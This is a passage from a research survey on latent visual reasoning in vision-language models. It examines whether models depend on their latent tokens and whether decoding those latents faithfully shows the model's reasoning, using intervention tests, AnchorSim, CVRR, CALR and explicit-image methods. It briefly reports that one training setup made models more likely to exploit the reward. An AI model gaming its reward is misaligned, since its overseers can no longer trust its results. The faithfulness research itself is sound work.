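| MVH, supervised | 100% (18) | 98% (125) | 98% (125) | 78% (308) |
| MVH, after RL | 100% (7) | 97% (34) | 98% (62) | 91% (58) |
| ILVR, first stage | 100% (48) | 100% (162) | 100% (168) | 100% (346) |
| ILVR, second stage | 100% (35) | 92% (120) | 91% (133) | 83% (390) |
| Monet, supervised | 90% (30) | 88% (43) | 87% (61) | 45% (77) |
| Monet, after RL | 50% (2) | 61% (28) | 62% (29) | 0% (2) |

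For MVH and ILVR, the markers alone, with no latents between them, preserve between 78% and 100% of these answers. In these cases, an inspector who decoded the latents to explain the answer would be examining a part of the response that the model can do without. Monet is a partial exception. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, its supervised version lost more than half of its 77 answers when only the markers remained. This shows that the model benefits from having latents there, but not that it depends on their particular contents.

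Many of these "gained" questions may be ones that the ban makes the model get wrong, rather than ones that latents helped it solve. Training has taught these models to open a latent block before answering, which the ban prevents. Other figures from Guo and colleagues imply that the ban lowers average accuracy by about 13 points for the first-stage ILVR and nine for the supervised MVH, leaving both below the original Qwen2.5-VL, which never had latents. For MVH after reinforcement learning, the most accurate of the six, the ban barely changed the average score.

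MVH may also be a less favourable case for visual content than its design suggests. Only the last ten of its 20 training targets relate to the question, and the main tests used eight latents per block. If the latents keep the order of their targets, the model never generated the question-related ones in those tests, and the tests replaced only the general ones. But changing the number of latents from four to 20 changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so adding the question-related ones doesn't seem to help much.

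### When the image contains the same information

If replacing the latents leaves accuracy unchanged, the latents weren't necessary, but they may still have influenced the answers. These models still have access to the original image when they answer, so a model might use its latents when they are available and fall back on the image when they are not.

Guo and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the latents by taking away the image. They recorded the latents that the supervised MVH generated while it could see the image, then inserted them while it answered with a blank image. On 58 questions from V*, accuracy was 84.5% with the original image, 22.8% with a blank image and 27.6% with a blank image plus the recorded latents. The latents recovered 7.8% of the lost accuracy. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −15% to 29%, so the latents might have contained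 no useful information or a modest amount. The model also had no practice in answering from latents alone.

Another test is to make the latents and the image disagree. Guo and colleagues inserted real latents from one question (the donor) while the model answered another, and checked whether it switched to the donor's answer. Across the six models, the answer matched the donor's in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance. The latents came from normal use, so an unnatural input can't explain this result.

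The 25% chance rate is too high for this comparison. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly gets 20% wrong, and if those errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick any particular one about 7% of the time even if the latents had no effect. The observed rates are roughly what one would expect without any transfer, and the fact that they fall below 25% is not further evidence against it.

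The donor's answer is also only a letter, which can stand for unrelated things in different questions. If the donor's latents show a red car and "red" was option B, a model that used those latents would have no reason to choose B for a question about the position of a dog. The same problem can arise in the pairs that ask about the same image. A twin test like the one for FLaRe would be more revealing, because its inserted thought implies a specific different answer to the original question. With mazes, the donor could be the same maze with a hole moved, so a model that followed the latents would give a different list of moves.

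A model can also find the same information in its written reasoning, which *UniVLR* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes. For training, *UniVLR* prints the written reasoning steps and the helper images on a single canvas. A vision encoder turns the canvas into 24 target vectors, and the model learns to generate latents close to them. At test time, the model generates 12 latents and then the answer, with no reasoning text.

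UniVLR scored 82.7% on V*, compared with 77.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL and 75.4% for a conventionally fine-tuned version. It also beat both on the three other benchmarks in the main comparison. UniVLR writes no reasoning after its latents, so the improvement can't come from such text. This makes it a better candidate for real dependence on the latents than systems that alternate between latents and text. But the accuracy gain alone doesn't prove that its answers depend on the latents, because the model can still use the image, and the alignment loss may have improved the language model's perception during training.

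The number of latents is another reason for caution. The 24 targets preserve the layout of the canvas, so if they run from top to bottom, the first 12 cover only its upper half. Jiang and colleagues compared different numbers of latents and chose 12 for testing. If the model can stop halfway through the canvas and still answer well, it may not need the latents to record all of its reasoning, and a reader who decoded them might see only part of the argument.

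### Extra computation and sharper attention

A latent block could also help without encoding a picture. Luo and colleagues suggest that it gives the model more computation steps, divides a problem into stages, or changes how the model attends to the input image.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain most of the results. Skipping the latents removes that computation, but it lowered no model's VisCoT score by more than 2.2 points. The marker-only test also removes it, and MVH and ILVR kept most of their answers. Monet's losses in that test and on GQA make this explanation more plausible, at least for some kinds of question.

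Attention to a latent does not prove that it contains anything useful. Viveiros and colleagues measured the share of attention from later text to a latent block, and found averages of 0.5% for LanteRn, 1.9% for Monet and 4.0% for LVR. When the latents were zeros, the shares rose to 2.2%, 7.1% and 5.2%.

Where a model attends within the image may matter more. Guo and colleagues found that MVH and ILVR concentrate on fewer parts of the image while generating latents than while writing the answer. To test whether this narrower focus could help, they removed the latent block and changed only how the model distributed its attention over the image as it answered. They tested each model on 18 to 78 questions that it had got wrong without latents.

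| Attention while answering | MVH, supervised | MVH, after RL | ILVR, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the latent steps | 47% | 39% | 36% |
| Equally concentrated, random places | 42% | 33% | 33% |
| On the relevant part of the image | 60% | 56% | 49% |

Copying the attention pattern from the latent steps made 36% to 47% of the answers correct, so attention can affect the outcome even without latents. But focusing attention just as strongly on random places did almost as well, and the difference was too small to be reliable. The benefit may therefore come partly from narrower attention in general rather than from attending to the right places. Even directing attention to the relevant part of the image left 40% to 51% of the questions unsolved, so attention can't account for the whole effect.

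## Why do models ignore their latents, and can training change that?

In LVR, LanteRn and Monet, most helper images are crops of a picture the model already has. The oracle latents are compressed versions of those crops, so they add nothing the model couldn't get from its input. Viveiros and colleagues argue that this choice of training data is a major reason models learn to bypass their latents. They tested this by retraining LanteRn on different data.

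### Crops and empty tokens

The researchers started with LanteRn's training set of about 143,000 questions and removed the roughly 30% that a large model could answer without the image. They then trained two versions of the system, one with oracle latents computed from the crop and the other with pause tokens, which are placeholders without content, in the same positions. Both versions did the same amount of computation, but only the first had access to the crop.

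When the first version received oracle latents at test time as well as in training, it scored 79% on new questions, the same as the pause-token version. Even perfect latents didn't measurably improve the score, so training was unlikely to favour a model that used them.

Next, the researchers masked the relevant region of the input image but still computed the oracle latents from the unmasked crop, so the latents now held information missing from the input.

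| What the model received | Original images | Relevant region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 79% | 75% |
| Latents from an unrelated region | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |
| Pause tokens, in training and testing | 79% | 59% |

With masked images, LanteRn lost 14 to 16 points when it didn't get the right latents. It can therefore learn to use its latents when the task requires them. The crop shows everything the mask hides, so the difference between 79% and 75% probably reflects detail lost when the crop is compressed into a few vectors.

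Masking isn't a practical remedy, because a model can't generate latents for a region it has never seen. The third experiment avoids this problem by using a task that a model could in principle solve from its input.

### Rotating Tetris-like shapes

Each question shows a shape A, a rotated copy B, and another shape C. The model has to choose which of four pictures shows C after the same rotation. Each shape is made of four to six joined squares, like a Tetris piece. Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on 4,000 of these questions and tested it on 400.

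| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 86% |
| Its own latents | 33% |
| Latents from another question's helper image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Pause tokens, in training and testing | 34% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The model clearly depends on the oracle latents here, but they make the task much easier than it sounds. Judging by its label, the helper image in the published example shows C already turned by the required angle. That is the correct answer without its colour, so the model only has to find the matching option. The 86% shows that the model can compare a latent with pictures, which is a simpler skill than reasoning through several steps.

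The model's own latents did not measurably outperform pause tokens, as scores of 30%, 33% and 34% on 400 questions are too close to tell apart. The generated latents had also collapsed, and the matching oracle latent was among the ten most similar to a generated latent no more often than chance.

Getting a model to use correct latents and getting it to generate them are therefore separate problems. The model didn't need correct latents with ordinary crops, and with rotations it used them but couldn't generate them. Better training data can get a model to use correct latents without improving its accuracy, because it may still be unable to generate them. LanteRn's training may make generation worse, since the model learns to answer from oracle latents and gets little practice with its own. Qwen did both with the discrete depth tokens described earlier, since it generated useful tokens and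 its answers depended on them.

The evidence comes from one system with three billion parameters, and the rotation task is synthetic. Still, the pause-token comparison takes little compute, and Viveiros and colleagues recommend it as a check on new datasets. If a model does as well with empty pause tokens as with oracle latents, the dataset's helper images are unlikely to teach it to use latents.

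### What the training losses leave open

The data may give a model no incentive to use its latents, but the losses don't require it to use them either. Luo and colleagues make this argument about systems such as Mirage and ILVR. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The model computes the latent $z$ from the question $q$, the image $v$ and the earlier text $t$. All three are still available when it writes its answer.
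2. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore work out directly from $q$, $v$ and $t$ whatever it would otherwise read from $z$, and give almost the same probabilities for the answer.
3. The text loss depends only on those probabilities, so it can't distinguish a model that uses $z$ from one that doesn't.
4. The alignment loss compares $z$ with the oracle latent. It constrains what the latent resembles, but it never checks what the model does with it.

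Both losses can therefore be as low as possible even when the model ignores its latents, so latent use is not statistically identifiable from this training signal.

The second step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because a real model can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass. In a large maze, a model that ignored its latents might not find the route within that limit, and the text loss would favour a model that used them. The argument shows that training allows a model to bypass its latents, but whether it does also depends on the task. Questions about crops are easy to answer without the latents, so the two explanations are compatible.

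### A perfect reconstruction that tells us nothing about the answer

Luo and colleagues express bypass as a conditional mutual information of about zero:

$$I(y; z \mid q, v, t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid q, v, t, z)}{p(y \mid q, v, t)}\right]$$

This measures how much the latent $z$ helps predict the answer $y$ beyond what the question, the image and the earlier text already provide. It is zero when, given those three, changing the latent doesn't change the answer's probabilities.

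For example, a researcher might keep the maze and the question fixed, asking for the first move each time. In half the runs she inserts a latent for a route that starts by going right, and in the other half one for a route that starts by going down. A decoder draws both routes perfectly.

| Model | Probability of "right" with the "right" latent | Probability of "right" with the "down" latent | Information |
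|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the latent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Follows the latent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |

In the first model, "right" has a probability of 0.9 overall and with each latent, so the fraction in the formula is always 1 and the information is 0 bits. In the second model, "right" has an overall probability of 0.5, so the information is $0.9 \log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log_2(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.53$ bits. The reconstructions are equally good for both models, so a researcher can't use them to tell the models apart.

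The example works only because the researcher varies the latent. In normal use, the model computes $z$ from $q$, $v$ and $t$, so fixing them leaves only one possible latent. The formula then gives zero even for the model that follows its latents. A value near zero is a sign of bypass only if something else, such as an intervention, varies the latent while $q$, $v$ and $t$ are fixed.

### AnchorSim: rewarding a difference

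Luo and colleagues developed AnchorSim to counter bypass. It adds a loss term that rewards dependence on the latents. They first train Qwen2.5-VL with Mirage's recipe, so that it alternates between text and blocks of eight latents, and then train it for one more epoch with AnchorSim.

For each piece of text, the program computes the next-token probabilities twice. The first time, the model has its full context. The second time, in the blind branch, it can't attend to any earlier latents. If the two sets of probabilities are the same, the latents contributed nothing. The anchoring loss therefore rewards the model for making them differ:

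$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{JSD}(p_{\text{full}},\, p_{\text{blind}})\big]$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1 bit. The training signal flows only through the full-context branch, so training doesn't directly reward the model for making its blind predictions worse. But the two branches share weights, so the blind predictions may still change.

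This term doesn't distinguish between helpful and harmful differences. If the blind branch gives "right" a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.15 bits whether the latents raise that probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. A teacher supplies the missing direction. It is a slowly updated copy of the model that also receives the correct answer in its prompt. It reads the latents that the student generated, and a second loss pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

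$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda L_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad L_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{JSD}(p_{\text{teacher}},\, p_{\text{full}})\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchoring loss. The researchers discard the teacher and the blind branch after training, so the finished model is no slower than before.

Across nine benchmarks, the original Qwen2.5-VL averaged 48.9%, the model trained with Mirage's recipe 59.7%, and AnchorSim 62.4%. Most of the total gain came with Mirage's recipe, largely from two benchmarks whose tasks also appear in the training data. AnchorSim's largest improvement over that recipe was on the 3D half of CV-Bench, where the score rose from 77.3% to 86.4%. The anchoring loss seems to contribute, since the V* score was 4.2 points, or eight questions, lower without it.

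The latents also influenced the answers more. When Luo and colleagues altered the first latent block and let the model regenerate the rest, 29% to 37% of AnchorSim's answers changed, compared with 15% to 17% before this stage. AnchorSim's accuracy, normally 60% on these questions, fell by up to nine points. Altering the text changed a similar share of answers in both models, so AnchorSim had not simply become less stable overall.

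### Is forced sensitivity the same as use?

A model can be sensitive to its latents without using what they depict. The blind branch removes the latents, so the anchoring loss can reward a model for depending on some latents being present, even if the wrong ones would work too.

A similar problem arose with input images. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for making different predictions when its input image is corrupted. Masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best. A completely black image worked less well because, according to the paper, it "encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content". The black image also made the model more likely to exploit the reward. Raising the weight of this reward from 0.02 to 0.04 made the model collapse. AnchorSim's blind branch resembles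 the black image because it removes everything, but the teacher should limit the damage.

The evidence on whether AnchorSim uses the content of its latents is mixed. Luo and colleagues replaced its latents with those from another example and kept the rest of the response fixed. The slope stayed close to 1, but they explain that the probabilities fell by a similar amount for most answers, which a slope doesn't measure. The changed answers in the other test are also hard to interpret. If 29 out of 100 answers change and accuracy falls by no more than nine points, at least ten of the changed answers must have been wrong already.

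A twin test like the one for FLaRe would show whether the new answers are the ones that the inserted latents imply.

It is also unclear what the blind branch removes. In the formula, it removes only the latents, but according to the paper's introduction, it also masks the visual inputs. If it does mask them, the model could increase the difference by relying more on the original image.

AnchorSim also doesn't require its latents to be decodable. Luo and colleagues define the latents' content by its function, as "answer-relevant, image-conditioned information", and the loss for this stage has no term that keeps the latents close to a helper image. The latents could become more important to the answer but harder to read.

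### Blocking the direct route

Another approach is to stop the model from getting the answer directly from the image. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* does this in the first stage of training, when visual information can reach the answer only through 16 latents.

The effect partly survives the second stage, which restores access to the image. On a task about locating objects, removing the latents from the finished model lowered its accuracy from 83.6% to 76.2%. A control model that had the same latents but never trained with the block scored 79.5% with or without them. The scores are consistent with a test of 122 questions, which would make the drop nine questions, and some of it may come from removing positions the model was used to. A second test is more convincing. When the researchers blocked the direct route again, the model still scored 70.5%, while the control scored 43.4%, no better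 than guessing. The latents evidently contained useful visual information, but the paper acknowledges that they are less directly interpretable than text or hand-designed visual steps.

In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) permanently block the direct route from the image to the answer. Their system, CVRR, runs the image and the question through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-VL. By then, the hidden states at the question's positions already contain much of the visual information. CVRR updates these states three more times with a single shared layer that can attend to the image features again each time. It then deletes the image features and generates the answer from the final states.

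CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, slightly above the original model's 79.6%. Replacing its final states with those from an example with a different answer lowered the score to 14.0%. Park and colleagues point out that this sensitivity confirms the design but doesn't by itself show that the model's computation is visually grounded.

They therefore swapped states between two images with the same question but different answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. The two figures sum to 100%, as expected if every question has two options and the answer always follows the inserted state. This result is almost inevitable, because the final state is the only difference between the two runs. A separate test shows that the repeated updates also affect the answer. Supplying image features from the wrong picture during the updates pulled answers in the wrong direction, and blocking access to those features largely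 removed the effect.

Blocking the direct route is not enough for some systems. Park and colleagues retrained six earlier latent systems, including LVR, Monet and SkiLa, under the same restriction. None scored above 39.8% on V*, while a version of CVRR with no visual information scored 37.2%. CVRR has an advantage because it starts from states in which the original model has already combined the image with the question. Those states scored 75.4% without further updates. CVRR also has no decoder, and nothing in its training makes the states readable.

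### CALR: training for use and readability together

In *CALR*, published in October 2026, Wei and colleagues tried to train a model to have two properties at once. A model has *latent reliance* if disabling its latents changes its answer, and *reasoning capability* if a fixed decoder, given only the latents, can recover a valid solution to the current problem. Their system solves maths problems and, like Render-of-Thought, takes its training targets from pictures of written solutions.

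As described earlier, the two systems that Wei and colleagues examined each failed one requirement. DLR's discrete codes failed the first, and Render-of-Thought's continuous latents failed the second. The researchers trace both failures to letting the model see the question while it learns to answer. The model can then satisfy the loss on the latents and the loss on the answer separately.

CALR's training removes that possibility in four steps:

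1. A program renders each written solution as an image, and the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a text-recognition model, converts it into 256 feature vectors.
2. A small network compresses these into 32 reference latents. It learns to keep them readable by DeepSeek-OCR2's own decoder, which stays frozen. The decoded text matches the original with a character similarity of 99.1%.
3. A reader, built on the same base model as the main system, learns to give the answer and write out the solution from the reference latents alone. It never sees the question.
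4. With the reader and the decoder frozen, the main model learns to generate 32 latents from the question.

The loss in the last step is

$$L = -\log p_{\text{reader}}(y \mid z) \;-\; \eta \log p_{\text{reader}}(c \mid z) \;-\; \lambda \log p_{\text{OCR}}(c \mid z),$$

where $z$ is the generated latents, $y$ the answer and $c$ the written solution, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Neither the reader nor the decoder receives the question, so information about the problem can reach them only through $z$. This closes the gap in the earlier losses, because a reader that ignored $z$ would have to give the same answer to every problem. The loss also doesn't compare $z$ with the reference latents directly. Any latents that work with both the reader and the decoder are acceptable.

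The model first learns to generate all 32 latents at once, then in four blocks of eight, where each block can build on the earlier ones. In the main version, the same model also writes the final answer and can see the question as it does so. To keep it from relying on the question instead of the latents, training hides the question from it in some examples and keeps the frozen reader in the loss.

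| | Render-of-Thought | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with its own latents | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| With another problem's latents | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| With the latents removed | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| With the question removed, latents kept | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| Solution steps found in the decoded text | 1% | 53% | 74% |
| Steps of another problem's solution found there | 1% | 13% | 7% |

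The accuracies come from 300 grade-school word problems. CALR depends on latents from the right problem even when the question is available, and it does almost as well without it. On the full test set, CALR scored 63.8%, compared with 37.8% for Render-of-Thought and 81.2% for written reasoning.

### Changing one intermediate value

A model could rely heavily on its latents, and those latents could be easy to read, for unrelated reasons. The latents might store the answer in one place and a readable solution in another, and the model might use only the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing one latent block in the middle of a solution.

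In the earlier problem about Ann's brother, the steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. A suitable donor would be a problem with the steps 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 5 = 21. It has the same final answer but a different intermediate value. If the model takes 16 from the donor and continues with the original problem, it should get 16 + 3 = 19, which is not the answer to either problem.

The researchers replaced the second of the four blocks with the donor's block and had the model regenerate the last two. Given the original first two blocks and the regenerated last two, the reader gave the predicted answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. When the researchers changed only the reader's copy of the second block, without regenerating the last two, the reader gave that answer in 0.8% of cases. The intermediate value therefore affects the answer through the later blocks, as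 it should in a chain of reasoning. Donors with the same intermediate value but a different final answer rarely changed the answer.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to faithful inspection, but the evidence is incomplete. The 74% is an average share of steps, so it doesn't show how often the whole decoded solution is valid, as the second requirement demands. Wei and colleagues also don't report how often the decoded solution agrees with the model's answer on the same problem, and they didn't decode the altered blocks to check that the blocks showed the donor's value.

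Generation is again the weak point. The frozen reader answered 96.7% of problems correctly from the reference latents but only 62.5% from latents the model generated. Tetris-like shapes showed a similar pattern, with a much larger gap.

### What a visual system would need

CALR's reader can do without the question because the input is text, and a written solution can restate every number that matters. A few latents can't restate a whole photograph, and the six retrained systems did poorly when they had to answer from their latents alone. Mazes are more promising because a drawing can hold all the walls and the route, especially with one latent per patch, as in Latent Sketchpad.

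For mazes, the helper images would have to show the route. One loss would train the latents so that a frozen decoder could recover the drawing from them alone, and another so that a frozen reader could name the moves without seeing the maze. Both losses would have to stay in place until training ends. The model would also need to train on its own latents, including imperfect ones.

*Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) combines some of these ideas for ordinary images. An attention mask gradually cuts the answer off from the image and the question, so it must rely on the latents. Additional losses tie some latents to particular places and meanings in the image. Other latents, which don't have these constraints, are meant to combine the evidence from the first group. An inspector could therefore read what the model found in the image and still miss how it reached its conclusion.

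Even if a decoder could read every latent, its picture might leave out some of the content, because a latent contains many numbers and the model could use differences between them that the decoder ignores. To rule this out, a researcher could decode each latent block into a picture, encode the picture again, and let the model continue from the result. If accuracy held up, the model wouldn't need anything the picture had lost. If the researcher then edited the route in the picture and the model's moves followed the new route, the picture would meet both conditions for faithful inspection. In normal use, this would add a decoding and an encoding step for every block, which would give up some of the speed that latents are meant to provide.

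## How do decodable latents compare with the alternatives?

A model's intermediate steps can be unconstrained latents, decodable latents, pictures or words. Nobody seems to have compared all four on one base model with the same training data and amount of computation. Researchers usually compare their own method with one or two others, often on tasks that suit it.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closest in *LaRe*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on a single dataset using several kinds of methods. The table shows their results for the four-billion-parameter version, averaged over seven benchmarks. The last column gives the average number of tokens generated with each method when the answer was correct.

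| Method | Intermediate steps | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Text | 62.5% | 175 |
| CCoT | Text | 67.6% | 184 |
| CoF | Text and image crops | 70.0% | 210 |
| MCOUT | Unconstrained latents | 65.5% | 96 |
| LVR | Latents with visual targets | 70.1% | 97 |
| LaRe | Latents with a reconstruction loss | 74.7% | 65 |

LaRe generates its latents in rounds. In each round, a small module uses the model's hidden states to select features from the input image and turns them into new latents. During training, a separate network learns to remove noise from image features $I_0$ with the help of the latents $Z$:

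$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, I_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t,\; Z\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original features remains. Such a network can also start from pure noise and produce image features from the latents, so LaRe's latents are decodable in principle. However, the network also receives the noisy features during training. When there is little noise, it can rely mostly on these features instead of the latents, so a low loss is weak evidence that the latents encode the image. The target also appears to be the input image, in which case a decoded picture would show the model's input rather than anything it inferred.

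In an ablation, removing the reconstruction loss lowered LaRe's accuracy from 62.9% to 56.6%, so the loss seems to help. But LaRe's lead over LVR may have other causes. LaRe returns to the image in every round, and LVR and CoF each had its own additional training stage.

### Does decodability cost accuracy?

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) test one part of this question more cleanly in *Cosine Misleads*. They trained five variants of LVR on the same three-billion-parameter model, using the same data, for 2,500 steps each. The standard variant kept its alignment loss throughout, while another dropped it after 1,500 steps and continued with the text loss alone.

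The standard variant scored 70.2% on V*, 49.7% on MMVP and 53.4% on BLINK, while the variant that dropped the loss at the end of training scored 69.6%, 49.3% and 51.4%. Keeping the latents tied to visual targets therefore didn't lower accuracy. Mirage and ILVR improved after they dropped their alignment losses, but they also received more training in that stage.

The paper's main result is only weak evidence that matching visual targets closely harms accuracy. Across the five variants, the latents' similarity to their targets had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy on V*. The negative correlation comes from two closely related variants, in which the first latents represent a wide area around the relevant region and later ones represent the region itself. These two had the highest similarity to their targets (0.78 and 0.77), and both scored only 57.1%. Among the other three, higher similarity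 went with slightly higher accuracy. The result does show that a close match doesn't guarantee good answers.

None of these variants had a decoder, so the experiment measures the effect of the training loss, not of readability. CoVT provides some evidence on readability, since training its depth latents through a decoder gave better results than matching the expert's features directly. CALR's latents were more readable and more accurate than those of Render-of-Thought, but CALR changed several parts of the training at once. So far, there is no clear sign that decodability lowers accuracy, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

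### Mull-Tokens

Unconstrained latents avoid the question of what a decoder should show. Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues (2025), in *Mull-Tokens*, describe a version whose latents can hold information from pictures or from words. They trained Qwen2.5-VL in three stages:

1. In the warm-up stage, a special token comes before each piece of a worked solution. Its hidden state has to predict that piece, which may be a word or a helper image.
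2. In the second stage, the researchers remove the worked solution and leave 20 of these tokens between the question and the answer. Only the answer counts towards the loss.
3. The third stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

Unlike Mirage, the system doesn't feed hidden states back in as input, so it can process all 20 positions in a single pass. This is faster than generating latents one by one. The system was also more accurate than a version that fed hidden states back.

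Ray and colleagues trained several alternatives on the same collection of datasets. The averages cover four benchmarks of spatial reasoning.

| What the model learned to do | Average | BLINK jigsaws |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| Reason in text | 48.9% | 69.3% |
| Reason in text, after RL | 48.5% | 72.0% |
| Alternate between text and image latents | 50.5% | 68.7% |
| Use Mull-Tokens | 53.9% | 74.0% |
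| Use Mull-Tokens, after RL | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Use Mull-Tokens, then write a rationale | 51.1% | – |

The paper's headline result is a 16-point gain on puzzles for Mull-Tokens over direct answers. The gain over text reasoning after reinforcement learning is 2.7 points.

The warm-up raised the score on BLINK from 59.2% to 65.9% when it used text alone, and to 66.8% when it used text and images. Ray and colleagues conclude that the tokens need to carry information from both text and images. But the replacement tests in *Ablate-to-Validate* hardly changed this system's accuracy, which fits better with the idea that the warm-up improved the language model itself.

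Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a person can't decode Mull-Tokens directly, and they suggest pairing them with a written rationale. The combination scored better than text reasoning alone, but it lost 2.8 of the 3.0 points that Mull-Tokens had gained over direct answers. The model writes the rationale after the tokens, with the image still available, rather than translating the tokens into text. The researchers had no reliable way to evaluate the rationales, and the model skipped them for some questions.

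### MCOUT

*Multimodal Chain of Continuous Thought for Latent-Space Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Pham and Ngo, 2025) uses an even simpler design, MCOUT. In the basic version, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as input five or ten times before answering. A second version first uses attention to combine the hidden state with image features, so each step can draw on the image again. Neither version uses helper images as targets.

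With a one-billion-parameter language model, MCOUT raised accuracy from 56.2% to 58.9% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 25.4% to 27.5% on MMMU, which has college-level questions. The paper describes the MMMU gain as about 8%, which is relative to the starting score. The absolute gain is 2.1 points, or about 19 questions out of 900, and both MMMU scores are close to what guessing would give. The version of MCOUT that returned to the image was no more accurate than the basic one.

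Pham and Ngo compared MCOUT with the same model without latent reasoning, so their results don't show whether it beats written reasoning. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, MCOUT beat plain chain-of-thought by three points with about half as many tokens but scored lower than CCoT, the other text method in the table.

### Explicit images

With an explicit image, an inspector sees the same picture that the model receives as input. There is no separate decoder that might add a convincing route of its own. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, MVoT, which alternates between written steps and generated pictures of the resulting state, such as a maze after each move. The model generates each picture as discrete tokens, and an additional loss penalizes tokens whose visual features are far from those of the correct tokens.

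Whether the model uses the picture is a separate question. *Sketch, Don't Paint*, from November 2026, tests this mainly on ThinkMorph, a seven-billion-parameter model that writes some text, generates a picture and then answers. The researchers kept the question and the text before the picture fixed, and either removed the picture or replaced it with noise, a grey canvas or a copy of the input image.

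| What followed the text | Maze planning | BLINK jigsaws | MMVP | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full picture | 72.2% | 63.3% | 81.3% | 58.1% |
| A rough version of it | 69.7% | 68.0% | 81.3% | 64.4% |
| A copy of the input image | 27.3% | 64.7% | 82.3% | – |
| No picture | 24.2% | 65.3% | 81.0% | 64.9% |

In mazes, the pictures are causal, because removing them lowers accuracy. The most informative replacement is a copy of the input, an ordinary picture of the right maze that lacks only the route, so an unfamiliar input can't explain the drop. But the experiment didn't include a picture with a different route, so it doesn't show that the answer would follow whatever route the picture contains.

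On jigsaws and MMVP, the pictures are *decorative*. ThinkMorph produced an answer before drawing in 41% of the jigsaws and 28% of the MMVP questions, and in those cases the answer stayed the same 98% of the time. On V*, the pictures are *harmful*, since the model does better without them. The category also depends on the model. Bagel-Zebra-CoT, built on the same base model, scored 52.9% on V* with its pictures but 40.3% without them.

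ThinkMorph normally refines each picture from random noise in 49 steps. With only eight steps, the picture is rough but the route is already visible. The rough picture led to the same moves as the full one in 65.8% of mazes, while two full pictures made from different noise agreed in 61.2%. The researchers therefore drew several rough sketches of each maze and stopped once three gave the same answer. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with a single full picture to 80.3%, using an average of 39 steps. A visual step evidently doesn't need to be refined much to be useful, which is encouraging for systems like Latent Sketchpad, whose decoded arrows and digits look rough.

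Drawing is slow, though. ThinkMorph took at most 1.1 seconds per question to answer directly, 17 to 38 seconds to reason in text, and 38 to 73 seconds to reason with pictures. Answering directly was the best option in nine of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Pictures that don't help but can still mislead

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) tested a similar idea on larger models. The model specifies an edit to the image, such as a highlighted object or an extra line, and a separate program, rather than the model itself, draws it and returns the result.

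The benchmark has 1,200 problems, with 100 in each of 12 categories. To exclude problems that don't require the picture, the researchers had one model describe each image in detail and another try to answer from the description alone. They dropped any problem the second model solved in at least three of five attempts. They then tested four models in four settings: reasoning in text, planning edits that were never drawn, receiving the edited image, and receiving an image with a plausible but wrong edit.

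Correct edits rarely improved the final score. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% with text and 44.6% with edited images, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% and 56.2%. Only OpenAI's o3 did better with the edits, by 0.3 points. Wrong edits lowered every model's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.5 points compared with the normal edits.

The contrast is clearest in the two categories with 3D scenes. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 63.4% with text, 63.6% with edited images and 50.0% with wrong edits. The models' answers depended on the edited images, even though the normal edits brought almost no benefit over text. Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish the *utility* of a visual step from the model's *dependence* on it.

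Part of the problem is that the program draws the requested edits poorly. A judge model rated nearly all the edits as relevant, with average scores of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, but its scores for how well the program carried them out were only 0.59 to 0.63. Better drawings might therefore have helped more. Wrong edits also changed the answer in 33% to 54% of cases, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

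### Crops that another model can check

Other systems zoom in on part of the image instead of drawing on it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan et al., 2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. One test replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the image and kept the text fixed. Another kept the crops and used GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the text.

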